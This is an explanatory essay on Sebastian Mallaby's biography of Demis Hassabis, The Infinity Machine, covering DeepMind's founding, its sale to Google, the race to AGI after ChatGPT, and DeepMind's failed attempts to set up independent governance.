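# Sebastian Mallaby on Demis Hassabis, DeepMind and the race to build AGI

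## Mallaby's work on finance and technology, and how the book was made

Sebastian Mallaby is a British journalist and author who writes mostly about finance. He is a senior fellow in international economics at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, and earlier spent thirteen years at the *Economist* and eight at the *Washington Post*. He also co-hosts *The Spillover*, a weekly CFR podcast about how events in politics, technology and markets affect one another. His CFR staff biography, *Sebastian Mallaby*, lists six books, on South Africa after apartheid, the World Bank, hedge funds, the central banker Alan Greenspan, venture capital and AI. The book on AI, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), is a biography of the researcher Demis Hassabis and a history of DeepMind, the laboratory he co-founded.

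Hassabis founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg, a machine-learning researcher, and Mustafa Suleyman, who had earlier set up a helpline for young Muslims. Google bought it in early 2014 for about $650 million. DeepMind became famous for AlphaGo, which beat a South Korean champion at the board game Go in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Suleyman now leads AI at Microsoft. Hassabis ran the laboratory until August 2026, when he became its chairman and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026).

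DeepMind's aim from the start was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence, which appears in the book's subtitle, means AI that is far better than the most capable people at almost every intellectual task. In 2010 nobody could say when either would produce anything to sell, so the founders had to find investors who would fund research without a product. Mallaby's previous book was about such investors.

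### *The Power Law*

That book, *The Power Law* (2022), is a history of venture capital, the business of buying stakes in young companies, most of which fail. A power law is a distribution in which a few outcomes make up most of the total. Wink quotes Mallaby's main figures in notes on the book. Horsley Bridge, an investment company, held stakes in venture funds that backed 7,000 startups between 1985 and 2014. Deals that took 5 percent of the capital produced 60 percent of the returns.

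The other 95 percent of the capital therefore produced 40 percent of the returns, and a dollar in the best deals returned about 28 times as much as a dollar elsewhere. If the whole portfolio had turned $100 into $300, $5 of it would have become $180 and the other $95 would have become $120. By contrast, Mallaby notes that the best 5 percent of subindustries in the S&P 500 share index accounted for 9 percent of its performance in 2018.

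Y Combinator, a firm that gives very young startups small sums and advice, reported an even steeper skew. It calculated in 2012 that two of its 280 companies had produced three-quarters of its gains, a figure from the book that Advisor Perspectives' *How Venture Capital Thrives by Betting on Weirdness* (2022) also cites. On average, each of those two gained roughly 400 times as much as each of the others. Mallaby thinks timidity is the more common mistake, because an investor can lose no more than the stake but can miss a hundredfold gain.

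Returns this skewed could also come from luck, an objection Mallaby takes seriously. He cites research from 2018 in which a venture firm's early successes help it to later ones, because founders seek out investors who already have a reputation. He replies that investors compete hard for the same deals, and that persuading founders to take their money is a skill. By his figures, the median fund did slightly worse than the stock market between 1979 and 2018, while the top 5 percent did far better.

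His larger claim is that investors help build companies by connecting people. Boston had the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and more military money than northern California in the 1950s, yet Silicon Valley pulled ahead in the 1970s and 1980s. The scholar AnnaLee Saxenian attributed this to the Valley's many small firms, whose staff talked freely and moved between companies, while Boston had a few large, secretive firms. Mallaby adds that the Valley was open partly because venture capitalists earn money by making introductions. Don Valentine of the firm Sequoia introduced Apple's founders to Mike Markkula, an early backer, and Sequoia later brokered the merger of PayPal and X.com. At his book launch, part of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Mallaby compared such investors to bees moving between flowers.

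Anecdotes like these come mostly from winners, and Wink complains of survivorship bias. The same notes include better evidence, a finding that startups do better when improved flights connect them with an investor. This is hard to explain by the investor having picked well in the first place.

### Investors as overseers

Investors who recruit a company's executives can also force them out, and Mallaby considers this part of the help they provide. He says stock markets, private equity and early venture capital all hold managers accountable. Public shareholders can vote or sell, private equity firms own companies outright, and early venture capitalists usually sit on the board. "Growth" investors, who put very large sums into private companies at a late stage, mostly do none of these things.

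*The Power Law* dates the habit to 2009, when the Russian investor Yuri Milner bought $300 million of Facebook shares and declined a board seat, leaving Mark Zuckerberg's control intact. Once founders could raise money on those terms, early investors lost influence over them. The venture firm Benchmark had supplied about 1 percent of the total funding for WeWork, an office-rental company. SoftBank invested $4.4 billion in WeWork in 2017, more than Benchmark had raised in 22 years. An executive at T. Rowe Price, another WeWork investor, recalled watching the valuation rise "and the corporate governance erode".

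Mallaby applies the same argument to AI, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on growth money and so have too little oversight. This is plausible as a description of who can sack whom, but it is less clear that more demanding investors would make the laboratories safer. WeWork's investors stood to lose their own money, whereas much of the harm that people fear from AI would fall on outsiders. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes almost the opposite danger. It argues that both companies have reduced the influence of profit-focused shareholders but remain exposed to others who want profit, including staff with equity and the large technology firms that supply computing power. Jeff Dean, who left Google in August 2026 to co-found a research company, gave a related reason for working outside a public company, saying the team could make decisions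 that were not purely in its financial interest.

Outside guardians of a company's mission are no easy substitute, since Weiss (2026) finds that they often lack the leverage or expertise to stand up to founders and investors. A stock-market listing might not bring the discipline that Mallaby credits to public shareholders, either. Whitehead, in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* (2026), points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have all written custom governance rules that depart from ordinary board oversight. Google also went public with two classes of shares so that its founders kept control. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues, as Mallaby does, that venture capital is a poor overseer of these companies, and proposes public ownership with oversight by Congress.

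Mallaby's view of the race limits what he can claim here. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, a *Spillover* episode from July 2026, he says that no laboratory can change the outcome by holding back while its rivals continue. If he is right, a tougher board at OpenAI might save its investors some money but do little to benefit anyone else.

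### OpenAI's costs and Google's cash

In a *New York Times* essay of 13 January 2026, Mallaby argued that AI's promise was real but that capital markets might not finance it for long enough. Futurism reported his most testable prediction, that OpenAI could run out of money within 18 months, or by July 2027. In a passage reposted by Sebrof, a forum user, Mallaby said that Microsoft, Amazon or another rich company would probably absorb it.

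At the book launch, Mallaby argued that the leading models are expensive to build and easy to swap, so a customer whose supplier raises prices can move to a rival. Google can bear years of thin returns because its other businesses pay for them, but OpenAI has no such business. He said leaked internal documents suggested that OpenAI needed $660 billion by 2030 before it broke even. It had just announced a $120 billion round, which would leave $540 billion, or four and a half more rounds of the same size. He thought the announced figure overstated the round, since much of the money was conditional or came as computing power.

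Fortune (2025) reported a similar estimate from analysts at the bank HSBC, who put OpenAI's shortfall near $200 billion after counting new commitments to buy cloud computing, including $250 billion of it from Microsoft. OpenAI itself projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*.

Revenue has since grown faster than this pessimism allowed for. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), counted $100 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July. A panel of skilled forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Some investors hoped that Anthropic alone would pass $100 billion by December, a figure the sceptical blog Where's Your Ed At calls fiction. Sales on this scale make it hard to argue that customers will not pay, but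 they do not resolve Mallaby's stronger point, which was about whether the companies can cover their costs.

OpenAI was still in business in December 2026, with seven months of Mallaby's original forecast to run. In mid-2026, in Prof G Media's *This Is How OpenAI Goes Broke*, he again saw a real chance that OpenAI would run out of money within 18 months. A forecast is hard to refute if its deadline moves with each interview, so the January version is the better test of his prediction.

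Evidence for his account of Google's advantage has also been mixed this year. Axios described DeepMind as the only major laboratory that did not have to prepare a stock-market listing while racing, and noted that Google was borrowing proportionately less than its large rivals to build data centres. But Nolan reported in August that the flagship model Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late. By then, Google's steady cash had not kept Noam Shazeer, a leader of the Gemini project, from leaving for OpenAI, or John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, from leaving for Anthropic. Google has since released Gemini 4, one of the strongest public models, so these setbacks did not put it out of the race.

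### How Mallaby made *The Infinity Machine*

Mallaby began looking for a new subject in mid-2022. He told The Wire China that AlphaGo and AlphaFold had caught his attention, and that Hassabis, whom he knew slightly from technology conferences, seemed a good central character for what was still a niche topic. He pitched the book in November 2022, and Hassabis agreed. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month.

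Mallaby worked on the book for nearly four years. He estimates that he spent thirty-five hours with Hassabis, having lost count after thirty. He also spoke to about a hundred other people, inside and outside DeepMind. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Infinity Machine*, they included Suleyman, by then estranged from Hassabis; Ilya Sutskever, for years OpenAI's leading scientist; and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now fears for human survival. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was not among them. The printed book has forty pages of references.

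The book's title comes from Go. The board has 361 points, so the first player has 361 possible moves and the second has 360 replies, which gives 129,960 positions after two stones. A third stone brings the number of possible sequences to more than 46 million. No machine can search every continuation, so AlphaGo had to learn which few were worth searching. Mallaby sees the same problem in AlphaFold, where a chain of amino acids could fold in an even larger number of ways. The title therefore describes a machine that makes sense of something close to infinity. Knowles, reviewing the book for the *Spectator* in *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (2026), reads the title more grandly, as a reference to Hassabis's hope of explaining the universe.

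Mallaby frames the book's moral questions through a comparison with J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the building of the atomic bomb. He had meant to raise the parallel tactfully, but his subjects brought it up first. Altman likes to mention that he shares Oppenheimer's birthday. Hassabis was pleased that DeepMind's first office stood near the London crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. In a passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby writes that Oppenheimer made the bomb "but he could not control its use", and asks whether Hassabis can do any better. The comparison fits Hassabis's dilemma better than his circumstances, because Oppenheimer worked for a government that owned the result, while Hassabis sold his laboratory to a company and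 competes with others.

### Access, reception and errors

Long access let Mallaby gather testimony during events, before anyone knew how they would turn out, but Hassabis had an interest in how the book portrayed him. Mallaby let him read the draft and comment but did not promise "to change a comma", terms he had first used with Greenspan. Hassabis disliked the chapter on his attempts to take DeepMind out of Google. Mallaby published it anyway, which is the best evidence of his independence.

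Other evidence is weaker. To show that he had not simply believed Hassabis's account of himself, Mallaby told the launch audience about a friend, a publisher with no technical training, who had lectured Hassabis on AI at a child's birthday party. Hassabis called the friend's idea very good, which shows only that he was polite. Before this book, Conversations with Tyler's *Sebastian Mallaby on Venture Capital (Ep. 143)* had already mentioned critics who thought Mallaby knew his subjects "perhaps too intimately". He also advises two venture firms, which is relevant to his views on investors. For the history of DeepMind, the lack of an interview with Altman probably matters more, because the book describes OpenAI's choices largely from other people's accounts.

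The book won the *Financial Times* Business Book of the Year award, worth £30,000, on 2 December 2026. Mallaby had already won for his biography of Greenspan, and he is the first author to win twice, according to *Mallaby becomes first two-time winner of FT Business Book of the Year* in Talking Biz News. The *Economist* called the book "rich and clearly written", and the *Times* praised its handling of the science. Knowles admired the life story and the thorough company history but objected to the hype, starting with a claim on the first page that AI will change more than anything since humans learned abstract thought some 70,000 years ago. Progress in AI since that review appeared in April has made the forecast easier to defend, but not the claim about when abstract thought began.

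Digitopoly's *Book review* identifies two gaps. Mallaby says little about how discoveries reach Google's products, and he leaves out public funders, a notable omission for an author whose subject is who pays for innovation. He rightly credits the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li for ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that set off the advances of 2012, but he does not credit the US National Science Foundation, which gave her half a million dollars in 2009 when nobody else would.

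Peter McCluskey, in *Book review*, on the forum LessWrong, calls the book "a very good history of DeepMind" and has no complaint about its explanations of AI, but he lists some slips. Mallaby mistakenly refers to Oxford's Future of Life Institute when he means the Future of Humanity Institute. McCluskey says the book's date for the emergence of abstract thought is misleading, because there are signs of it much earlier. He also doubts the comparison of OpenAI's GPT-2 model with a four-year-old and of GPT-3, a year later, with a nine-year-old, and suspects that Mallaby judged the models by their most impressive answers. Mallaby also does not challenge Hinton's remark that no less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one, to which McCluskey offers counterexamples such as the parasite *Toxoplasma* in mice. These slips do not affect the main story. McCluskey mentions elsewhere a gap that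 is more relevant to it, which is that the book says little about why DeepMind turned down Elon Musk's offer to buy it in 2014, the year before Musk helped to found OpenAI.

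## How the book says the race to AGI began

Mallaby describes a race to AGI that no one intended to start. Each step made sense to the person who took it and gave someone else a reason to hurry. When DeepMind began in 2010, it had hardly any competitors and no customers. Thirteen years later, Hassabis was describing his situation as wartime.

### A laboratory without rivals

In a 2009 lecture, Shane Legg predicted that superintelligence would arrive around 2030 and might do things people could not control. On the recording, a listener complains that Legg has offered no remedy, and Legg, half laughing, repeats the question. Mallaby told Ferriss, in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, that annihilation is absurd to contemplate and that absurdity is close to humour. Hassabis and Legg bonded over this lecture, so they were thinking about the danger before they founded DeepMind.

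Hassabis's answer was the singleton scenario, in which a single laboratory with no rivals would build AGI slowly and safely for everyone. He imagined elite scientists working together in a secluded research centre. His models included the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and *Ender's Game*, a novel about a boy who trains on a space station and saves humanity from aliens. Hassabis had Mallaby read the novel before one of their first interviews, then told him over dinner that he saw himself in the boy.

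A developer who expects a rival to finish first has to hurry or lose any say in the outcome, and so cannot stop and test as it could without rivals. The plan therefore needed nearly all the best researchers to join one team, and it needed long-term funding. Gathering the researchers in one team did not look absurd in 2010, because AI could not reliably recognise a photograph of a cat and few people thought AGI worth attempting. Funding was harder to get. Hassabis told his Stanford audience, in a conversation published by McDowell (2026), that the business plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, which confused the few venture capitalists he could find in Britain.

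### The shortage of money and the sale to Google

Hassabis found his first large backer in San Francisco, at a conference for people who expected superhuman AI. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and a keen chess player, became interested when Hassabis talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight. Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, paid $2 million for half of DeepMind. At his Council on Foreign Relations book launch, Mallaby called this a derisively small amount, but Hassabis had no other offer.

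Founders Fund's enthusiasm depended heavily on one partner, Luke Nosek, who flew to London for board meetings and came back excited. His colleagues stayed in California and asked what the product would be, more insistently as the sums grew. In the third funding round, the firm pulled out of leading the investment at the last minute, though it still contributed. McCluskey, in his *Book review*, finds it bizarre that Thiel considered AI too mainstream by late 2012. But that was the year Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory made its breakthrough in image recognition. Large companies soon began competing for researchers, and DeepMind's salaries rose while its main investor was losing interest.

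Elon Musk had met Hassabis through Founders Fund. Musk argued that a colony on Mars would protect humanity from disaster on Earth, and Hassabis pointed out that a hostile AI could follow the colonists there. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson tells the same story in Readly's *The control key* (2023), and adds that Musk sat silent for almost a minute and then invested $5 million in DeepMind to keep watch on it. A few weeks later, Musk helped bring the company to the attention of Larry Page, Google's co-founder, by describing it to him. Musk later fought to stop Page from getting control of DeepMind.

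In 2013 Hassabis went to dinner with Mark Zuckerberg, mainly to pressure Google, which also wanted to buy DeepMind, to move faster. Zuckerberg told him that AI would be central to Facebook. To test this, Hassabis praised augmented reality and 3D printing, and Zuckerberg was just as excited about those. Facebook offered more money than Google, but Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more than other technologies. He turned Musk down because Musk had no serious computing power. Musk and Nosek still tried to raise money to stop Google. During a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour in an upstairs closet on a video call with Hassabis, and Musk told him that Page should not control the future of AI.

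Google announced the purchase in January 2014. Mallaby puts the price at about $650 million, while Fortune (2023), drawing on Isaacson, puts it at $500 million. Mallaby told Goldsmith in *The Many Challenges of AI Safety* that the terms barred military uses of DeepMind's AI and promised an ethics committee separate from Google's corporate leadership. Google then spent nearly $10 billion on DeepMind's research over ten years, which is why Mallaby rejects the common British complaint that Hassabis sold too cheaply.

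McCluskey replies that OpenAI and Anthropic later showed an independent laboratory could raise enough money, though with difficulty. But they raised their billions after language models had begun to work, whereas DeepMind's best result in 2013 was a program that played old video games. The sale solved DeepMind's money problem but damaged the rest of the plan. Google already had an AI laboratory, Google Brain in California, and did not merge the two, so DeepMind had a rival inside its parent company for the next nine years. The sale also gave people who distrusted Google a reason to want a competitor.

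### The SpaceX meeting and the founding of OpenAI

The safety board that resulted from the sale met only once, in August 2015, at the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk, a board member, hosted Hassabis, Page, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and a few others, according to Isaacson's account in Time. Hassabis's side described DeepMind's plans, and Musk left convinced that the board was a sham.

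The board's membership alone makes this outcome unsurprising. Google owned DeepMind and could ignore the board's advice. Musk had tried and failed to buy the company, and by Mallaby's account he was still bitter and called Hassabis an evil genius, citing a computer game of that name that Hassabis had once worked on. Musk and Hoffman could also afford to fund a competitor, so Hassabis took a greater risk the more openly he spoke.

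In December Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory that promised to develop AI for humanity and share it. Lashinsky (2015), in *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, named Musk and Hoffman, who had both been at the SpaceX meeting, as funders. Mallaby writes that they had come as guests, listened to DeepMind's plans and "used what they had heard to double-cross" Hassabis. He says that for believers in the singleton this was the Fall, and he titles the chapter "Out of Eden".

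*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reprints an email exchange from the court records of Musk's later lawsuit against Altman. In it, Altman set out a plan for a new AI laboratory and asked Musk for at least public support, which would help with recruiting. Musk answered "Agree on all" on 24 June 2015, some weeks before the SpaceX meeting, so he cannot have got the idea for OpenAI from what Hassabis said there. The timing still reflects badly on Musk, because it means he hosted a confidential briefing by a laboratory he had already agreed to compete with. It also weakens Isaacson's account that disappointment with the meeting sent Musk looking for ways to counter Google. The June exchange does not settle what Hoffman knew or intended in August.

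Musk's own explanation is that Page did not care about safety. He told an interviewer that Google had perhaps two-thirds of the world's AI researchers and practically unlimited money, and that Page had called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans over machines (Fortune, 2023). Accounts differ on when that quarrel happened. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) places it at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Isaacson places it at Musk's 2013 party, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. If July 2015 is right, the quarrel came after Musk had endorsed Altman's plan and cannot have caused that endorsement. The 2013 date fits much better with Musk's attempt to block DeepMind's sale to Google.

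Mallaby thinks Musk wanted to dominate the new industry and, having failed to buy DeepMind, preferred that nobody build AI if he could not. The record is consistent with both fear and ambition as motives. In November 2015, in emails that OpenAI later published, Altman proposed bylaws requiring board approval before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. The message was private, which suggests he did not write it for show, though the proposal required no sacrifice from him at the time.

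DeepMind's most immediate loss was Ilya Sutskever, who left Google to become OpenAI's chief scientist on a salary of $1.9 million, after what Musk called one of his toughest recruiting battles. Page stopped seeing Musk socially over it. Hassabis now had a competitor that also claimed to be the responsible one, but DeepMind was so far ahead that, in Mallaby's telling, its leaders did not seriously worry until ChatGPT was released.

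### Games, proteins and the late turn to language

They were confident because their method was working. Deep learning trains a network of simple computing units, loosely modelled on brain cells, to find patterns in large amounts of data. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a reward or penalty, and gradually learns to favour actions that bring rewards. Mallaby compares deep learning to reading every book in a library and reinforcement learning to finding out from experience what happens when you tip over a glass. DeepMind combined the two methods from about 2012.

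The earliest test was Pong, a 1970s game in which two bats hit a ball back and forth. DeepMind's program received only the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen, not the ball's position. Hassabis recalls that for months it lost every game 21–0 while the money was running out, and that he wondered whether he had started ten or twenty years too early. Then it won a point, then whole games, and the team went on to other Atari titles.

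AlphaGo applied the combination to Go. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with expert-written rules and very fast search, but that approach had failed in Go. Every Go piece has the same value, and strong players rely on a feel for patterns that they struggle to put into rules. AlphaGo first learned these patterns from human games. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing millions of games against itself. During the 2016 match, AlphaGo played strategies that human professionals had not found in centuries of study. Hassabis had been waiting for a machine to produce a new idea before he turned to science, and he began work on proteins as soon as the team came home.

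What a protein does depends largely on the shape its chain of amino acids folds into. Over about fifty years, biologists had worked out by experiment the shapes of some 150,000 of the roughly 200 million known proteins. This gave DeepMind very little data to learn from, so it added the sequences of related proteins from other organisms, which are cheap to obtain. Parts of the chain that tend to mutate together are often close to each other in the folded shape, so comparing related sequences gives clues about structure.

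After two years AlphaFold was the best system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and the team's leader wanted to declare victory because he thought the full problem was impossible to solve. Hassabis sat in on meetings, judged that the scientists still had plenty of ideas, and replaced the leader. By 2020 AlphaFold could predict shapes accurately enough to be useful in medicine. DeepMind later gave away predictions for all 200 million proteins, and Hassabis says three million researchers have used them.

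Meanwhile, in 2017, researchers elsewhere in Google had published the technique that would matter most for the race. The transformer is a neural-network design that compares each item in a sequence, such as a word, with the others to determine which ones affect its meaning. Earlier designs processed text one word at a time, but the transformer can make these comparisons in parallel, so it can learn from far more text. Sutskever read the paper the day it appeared, ran down the corridor to his colleague Alec Radford and told him to drop what he was doing and build a language model with a transformer. Sutskever told Mallaby that he had been thinking about how to model sequences since his doctorate.

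Hassabis was sceptical of both language models and the transformer, according to Hidden Forces' *The God Machine*. His successes with games help explain why. A program learning a game can generate its own training data by playing, and the score shows how well it is doing. A model that predicts the next word has no such score and learns about the world indirectly, from what people have written. This looked less promising to researchers who thought intelligence came from acting in a world. Mallaby writes that Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as engineering, "all brute force and no intelligence".

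Language models improved greatly, and fairly predictably, as developers gave them more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), more data and more computing power. McCluskey says that DeepMind underestimated this effect around 2019 and so fell behind for a while. DeepMind cannot have been simply ignorant of it for long, because AlphaFold's second version used a transformer, and before ChatGPT appeared another DeepMind team produced Chinchilla, an influential study of how language models improve with size and data.

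Mallaby puts much of the blame on Google, which he portrays as too large, too political and too cautious. The blog Millicosm objects in its *Book review* from August 2026 that the same company invented the transformer and designed its own AI chips. The reviewer thinks Hassabis spread the laboratory's effort over weather forecasting, theorem-proving and other projects because he never really acted as though AGI were close. That is harsh on a man who had talked about little else since his teens, but the book's account of Google doesn't explain why DeepMind's leaders still preferred other work when they had the money, the chips and eventually the evidence.

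### ChatGPT and Google's response

Until late 2022 the leading laboratories were fairly careful about releasing language models to the public. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded because they thought OpenAI was not safe enough, had built a chatbot but not released it. As McCluskey recounts, OpenAI heard a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release its chatbot, and rushed out ChatGPT. OpenAI's staff did not foresee how popular it would be.

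Mallaby concludes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Before then, a company that held back a chatbot lost little, because nobody knew whether the public wanted one. Afterwards, it could lose users and investors with each month of testing. Hassabis told Mallaby that this was wartime and that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". The book, as quoted by McCluskey, dates the remark to five months after the launch. Mallaby placed it right after the announcement when he spoke at the CFR event, but the book's date is probably more reliable.

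Google's behaviour supports the claim. Within about three months it announced Bard, an unreliable chatbot that few people admired. In April 2023 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge. The two groups were eight time zones apart and, Mallaby says, disliked each other after years of competition. The merged laboratory built Gemini, the family of models that replaced Bard. Hassabis, who had wanted to develop AGI away from commercial pressure, now ran Google's main commercial product.

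"Crumbled" is still slightly too strong. The incentives were already weak, since a single false rumour about Anthropic was enough to make OpenAI abandon its caution. Some restraint also survived. In 2026 Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model, which was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, only to a restricted list of organisations. A laboratory can still release a model gradually when the danger is obvious and its other products are selling well.

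Mallaby says Google overtook OpenAI within two and a half years of the merger. That fits the end of 2025, when many people thought Gemini was the best model and OpenAI declared the "code red" mentioned in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma*. By the summer of 2026, though, Mallaby was describing Anthropic as the leader, and Millicosm's reviewer was predicting Google's "slow slide into irrelevance". Gemini 4 has since put Google back among the leaders. Google's search business has also held up better than many people expected in 2023, when chatbots seemed likely to replace it. Mallaby told Ferriss that Google now gets more clicks on its search links than before and charges more for each click.

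### Whether the race was inevitable

Mallaby tends to think a race like this was bound to happen. His best evidence is that the pattern kept repeating. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI to be safer than DeepMind, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to be safer still, and Musk started xAI after years of warning about extinction. Mallaby called the first of these rivalries "a competitive safety thing" when he spoke to Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*. Anyone who believes that AGI is coming and that the current leader can't be trusted has a moral reason to enter the race, and each entrant makes the others more anxious. He also thinks people can rarely resist a great discovery. When Hinton was asked why he carried on with research he feared, he echoed Oppenheimer and admitted that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

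This is why Mallaby thinks one laboratory's restraint changes little. He told Goldsmith that the race would go on even if Hassabis resigned to become a professor, and he now looks to governments to slow it. The book also has a sentence to the effect that rivalry with China made it almost impossible to contain the rivalry among American companies.

McCluskey thinks that sentence is wrong, though he is unsure whether Mallaby is giving his own opinion or Hassabis's. He points out that the book has already spent many pages showing Altman and Musk setting off a race for reasons unrelated to China. He suspects that China is mostly an excuse for people who want to compete anyway. He adds that states have signed treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons despite being more hostile to each other than America and China are today.

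McCluskey is right that China doesn't explain why the race began, though it may well make the race harder to stop now. In 2015, Musk said he feared Google, and OpenAI later rushed out ChatGPT because of Anthropic. Mallaby himself dates the "China shock" to the start of 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a surprisingly strong model.

The nuclear precedent is weaker than McCluskey suggests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 kept most other countries from acquiring the bomb, while the United States and the Soviet Union continued to enlarge their own arsenals. Enemies can evidently agree to restrain third parties, but that is much easier than agreeing to restrain themselves. Mallaby accepts this much, and told Ferriss that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was no easier to negotiate with than China's government is today.

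Personal rivalry also explains less than it seems to. If Hassabis had accepted Musk's offer and OpenAI had never existed, Google would still have had Google Brain and the transformer, which it published for anyone to use. Facebook was also already trying to buy its way into the field. A singleton would have required all of these companies, and every researcher who disliked the person in charge, not to compete, and Hassabis could not get that even inside Google.

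The speed of the race was much more a matter of chance. OpenAI hired Sutskever only after a long struggle with Google, and he saw at once what the transformer was for. If Google had kept him, OpenAI might have taken years longer to build a good language model, or somebody at Google might have listened to him. Without the false rumour, OpenAI would probably have tested ChatGPT more and released it later, but Anthropic had an unreleased chatbot of its own, so the public probably would not have waited very long.

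## Why DeepMind's attempts at outside oversight failed

For about four years, DeepMind's founders tried to give people outside Google a say over what Google did with their technology. Mallaby tells the story in the chapter of *The Infinity Machine* that Hassabis disliked, which also ran in the magazine *Colossus*. The talks were code-named Project Mario, and Hassabis wanted them kept secret. Mallaby told Goldsmith that he learned of them from leaks, and that Hassabis's general counsel then tried to tell him he couldn't publish.

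### Project Mario

Mallaby says Google "kind of reneged" on the ethics committee it had promised when it bought DeepMind. The committee met only once, in August 2015. That same month, Google announced a new parent company, Alphabet, which would own Google and several smaller businesses. This gave DeepMind's founders a chance to ask for a separate place in the group.

A term sheet (the outline of a deal, usually not binding) from the summer of 2016 proposed a nine-member board for DeepMind inside Alphabet. DeepMind and Alphabet would each supply three members, and the other three would be independent. Normally the owner of a subsidiary appoints its whole board and can replace it at will. Under this "3-3-3" plan, Alphabet would still have owned DeepMind, but its three members would have needed two more votes to pass a decision. Whichever side chose the independent members could hope to control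 six seats.

Sundar Pichai, by then Google's chief executive, objected with some justification that AI was core to Google. That July, DeepMind announced that its software had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40 percent, and Google was putting machine learning into most of its products. As DeepMind's research improved, Google stood to lose more by letting other people govern it.

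Hassabis and his colleagues then planned to leave. The plan relied on $5 billion in pledges, including $1 billion from Reid Hoffman, who, according to the book, had double-crossed Hassabis over OpenAI. The total was about half of what Google eventually spent on DeepMind's research over ten years. It would have paid for a new laboratory for several years, but Google refused to sell DeepMind, so the founders' real threat was to walk out and take as many of the staff as would follow.

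In June 2017 they told staff about a more radical structure called a global interest company. It would have no shareholders, pay no dividends and be bound to a charter. Without shareholders, who can vote out a company's directors, nobody could replace DeepMind's directors for putting safety ahead of profit. The charter would set the directors' goals instead, although somebody would still have had to enforce it. A second term sheet, in 2018, provided $15 billion over ten years. Long-term funding was as important as the charter, because a laboratory that must ask for money every year has to please whoever provides it.

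The deal collapsed, and Google kept full ownership. Mallaby told Goldsmith that the effort faded away after 2019. According to McCluskey's *Book review*, Suleyman had been the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board but lacked the political skills for it. In 2019 he went on leave while DeepMind looked into complaints about how he managed staff, and at the end of the year he moved to a policy job at Google. That December Pichai, who had objected in 2016, also became chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

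### Earlier reporting on the talks

Two journalists reported parts of this story before Mallaby. In 2019, Hal Hodson wrote in *1843*, a magazine published by the *Economist*, that an agreement accompanying the sale to Google would put an ethics board in control of any AGI DeepMind built. Hodson's source considered this solid legal protection. In May 2021, Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that DeepMind had spent years seeking a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, and that its leaders had recently told staff the talks were over. Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024) also covers the global interest company.

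Olson gives a later end date than Mallaby, but both can be right if the talks had stalled by 2019 and staff heard about it only in 2021. Hodson's account is harder to reconcile with Mallaby's claim that Google reneged. Perhaps the agreement was valid but of little use, since it covered a technology that did not yet exist and left Google free to use whatever DeepMind built in the meantime. Mallaby's account is the fullest of the three and draws on his interviews with both Hassabis and Suleyman. Both men wanted the deal, so readers learn more about their reasons than about Google's.

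### Whether the overseers were the problem

Mallaby concludes from the failure that outside overseers have distorted incentives of their own. This is plausible in principle, because a reviewer with no stake in a company gains little when it does well but may win a reputation for independence by criticising it. Mallaby cites three other cases in support.

DeepMind Health built an app called Streams to alert doctors to kidney injury. In 2016 Suleyman appointed nine unpaid reviewers to examine its work and publish their findings. The reviewers could embarrass DeepMind but not stop it from doing anything. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, found that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken data protection law. The trust had given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test the app, and had not properly informed the patients.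 In 2016 Hodson had revealed the scale of the data sharing in an article for *New Scientist*.

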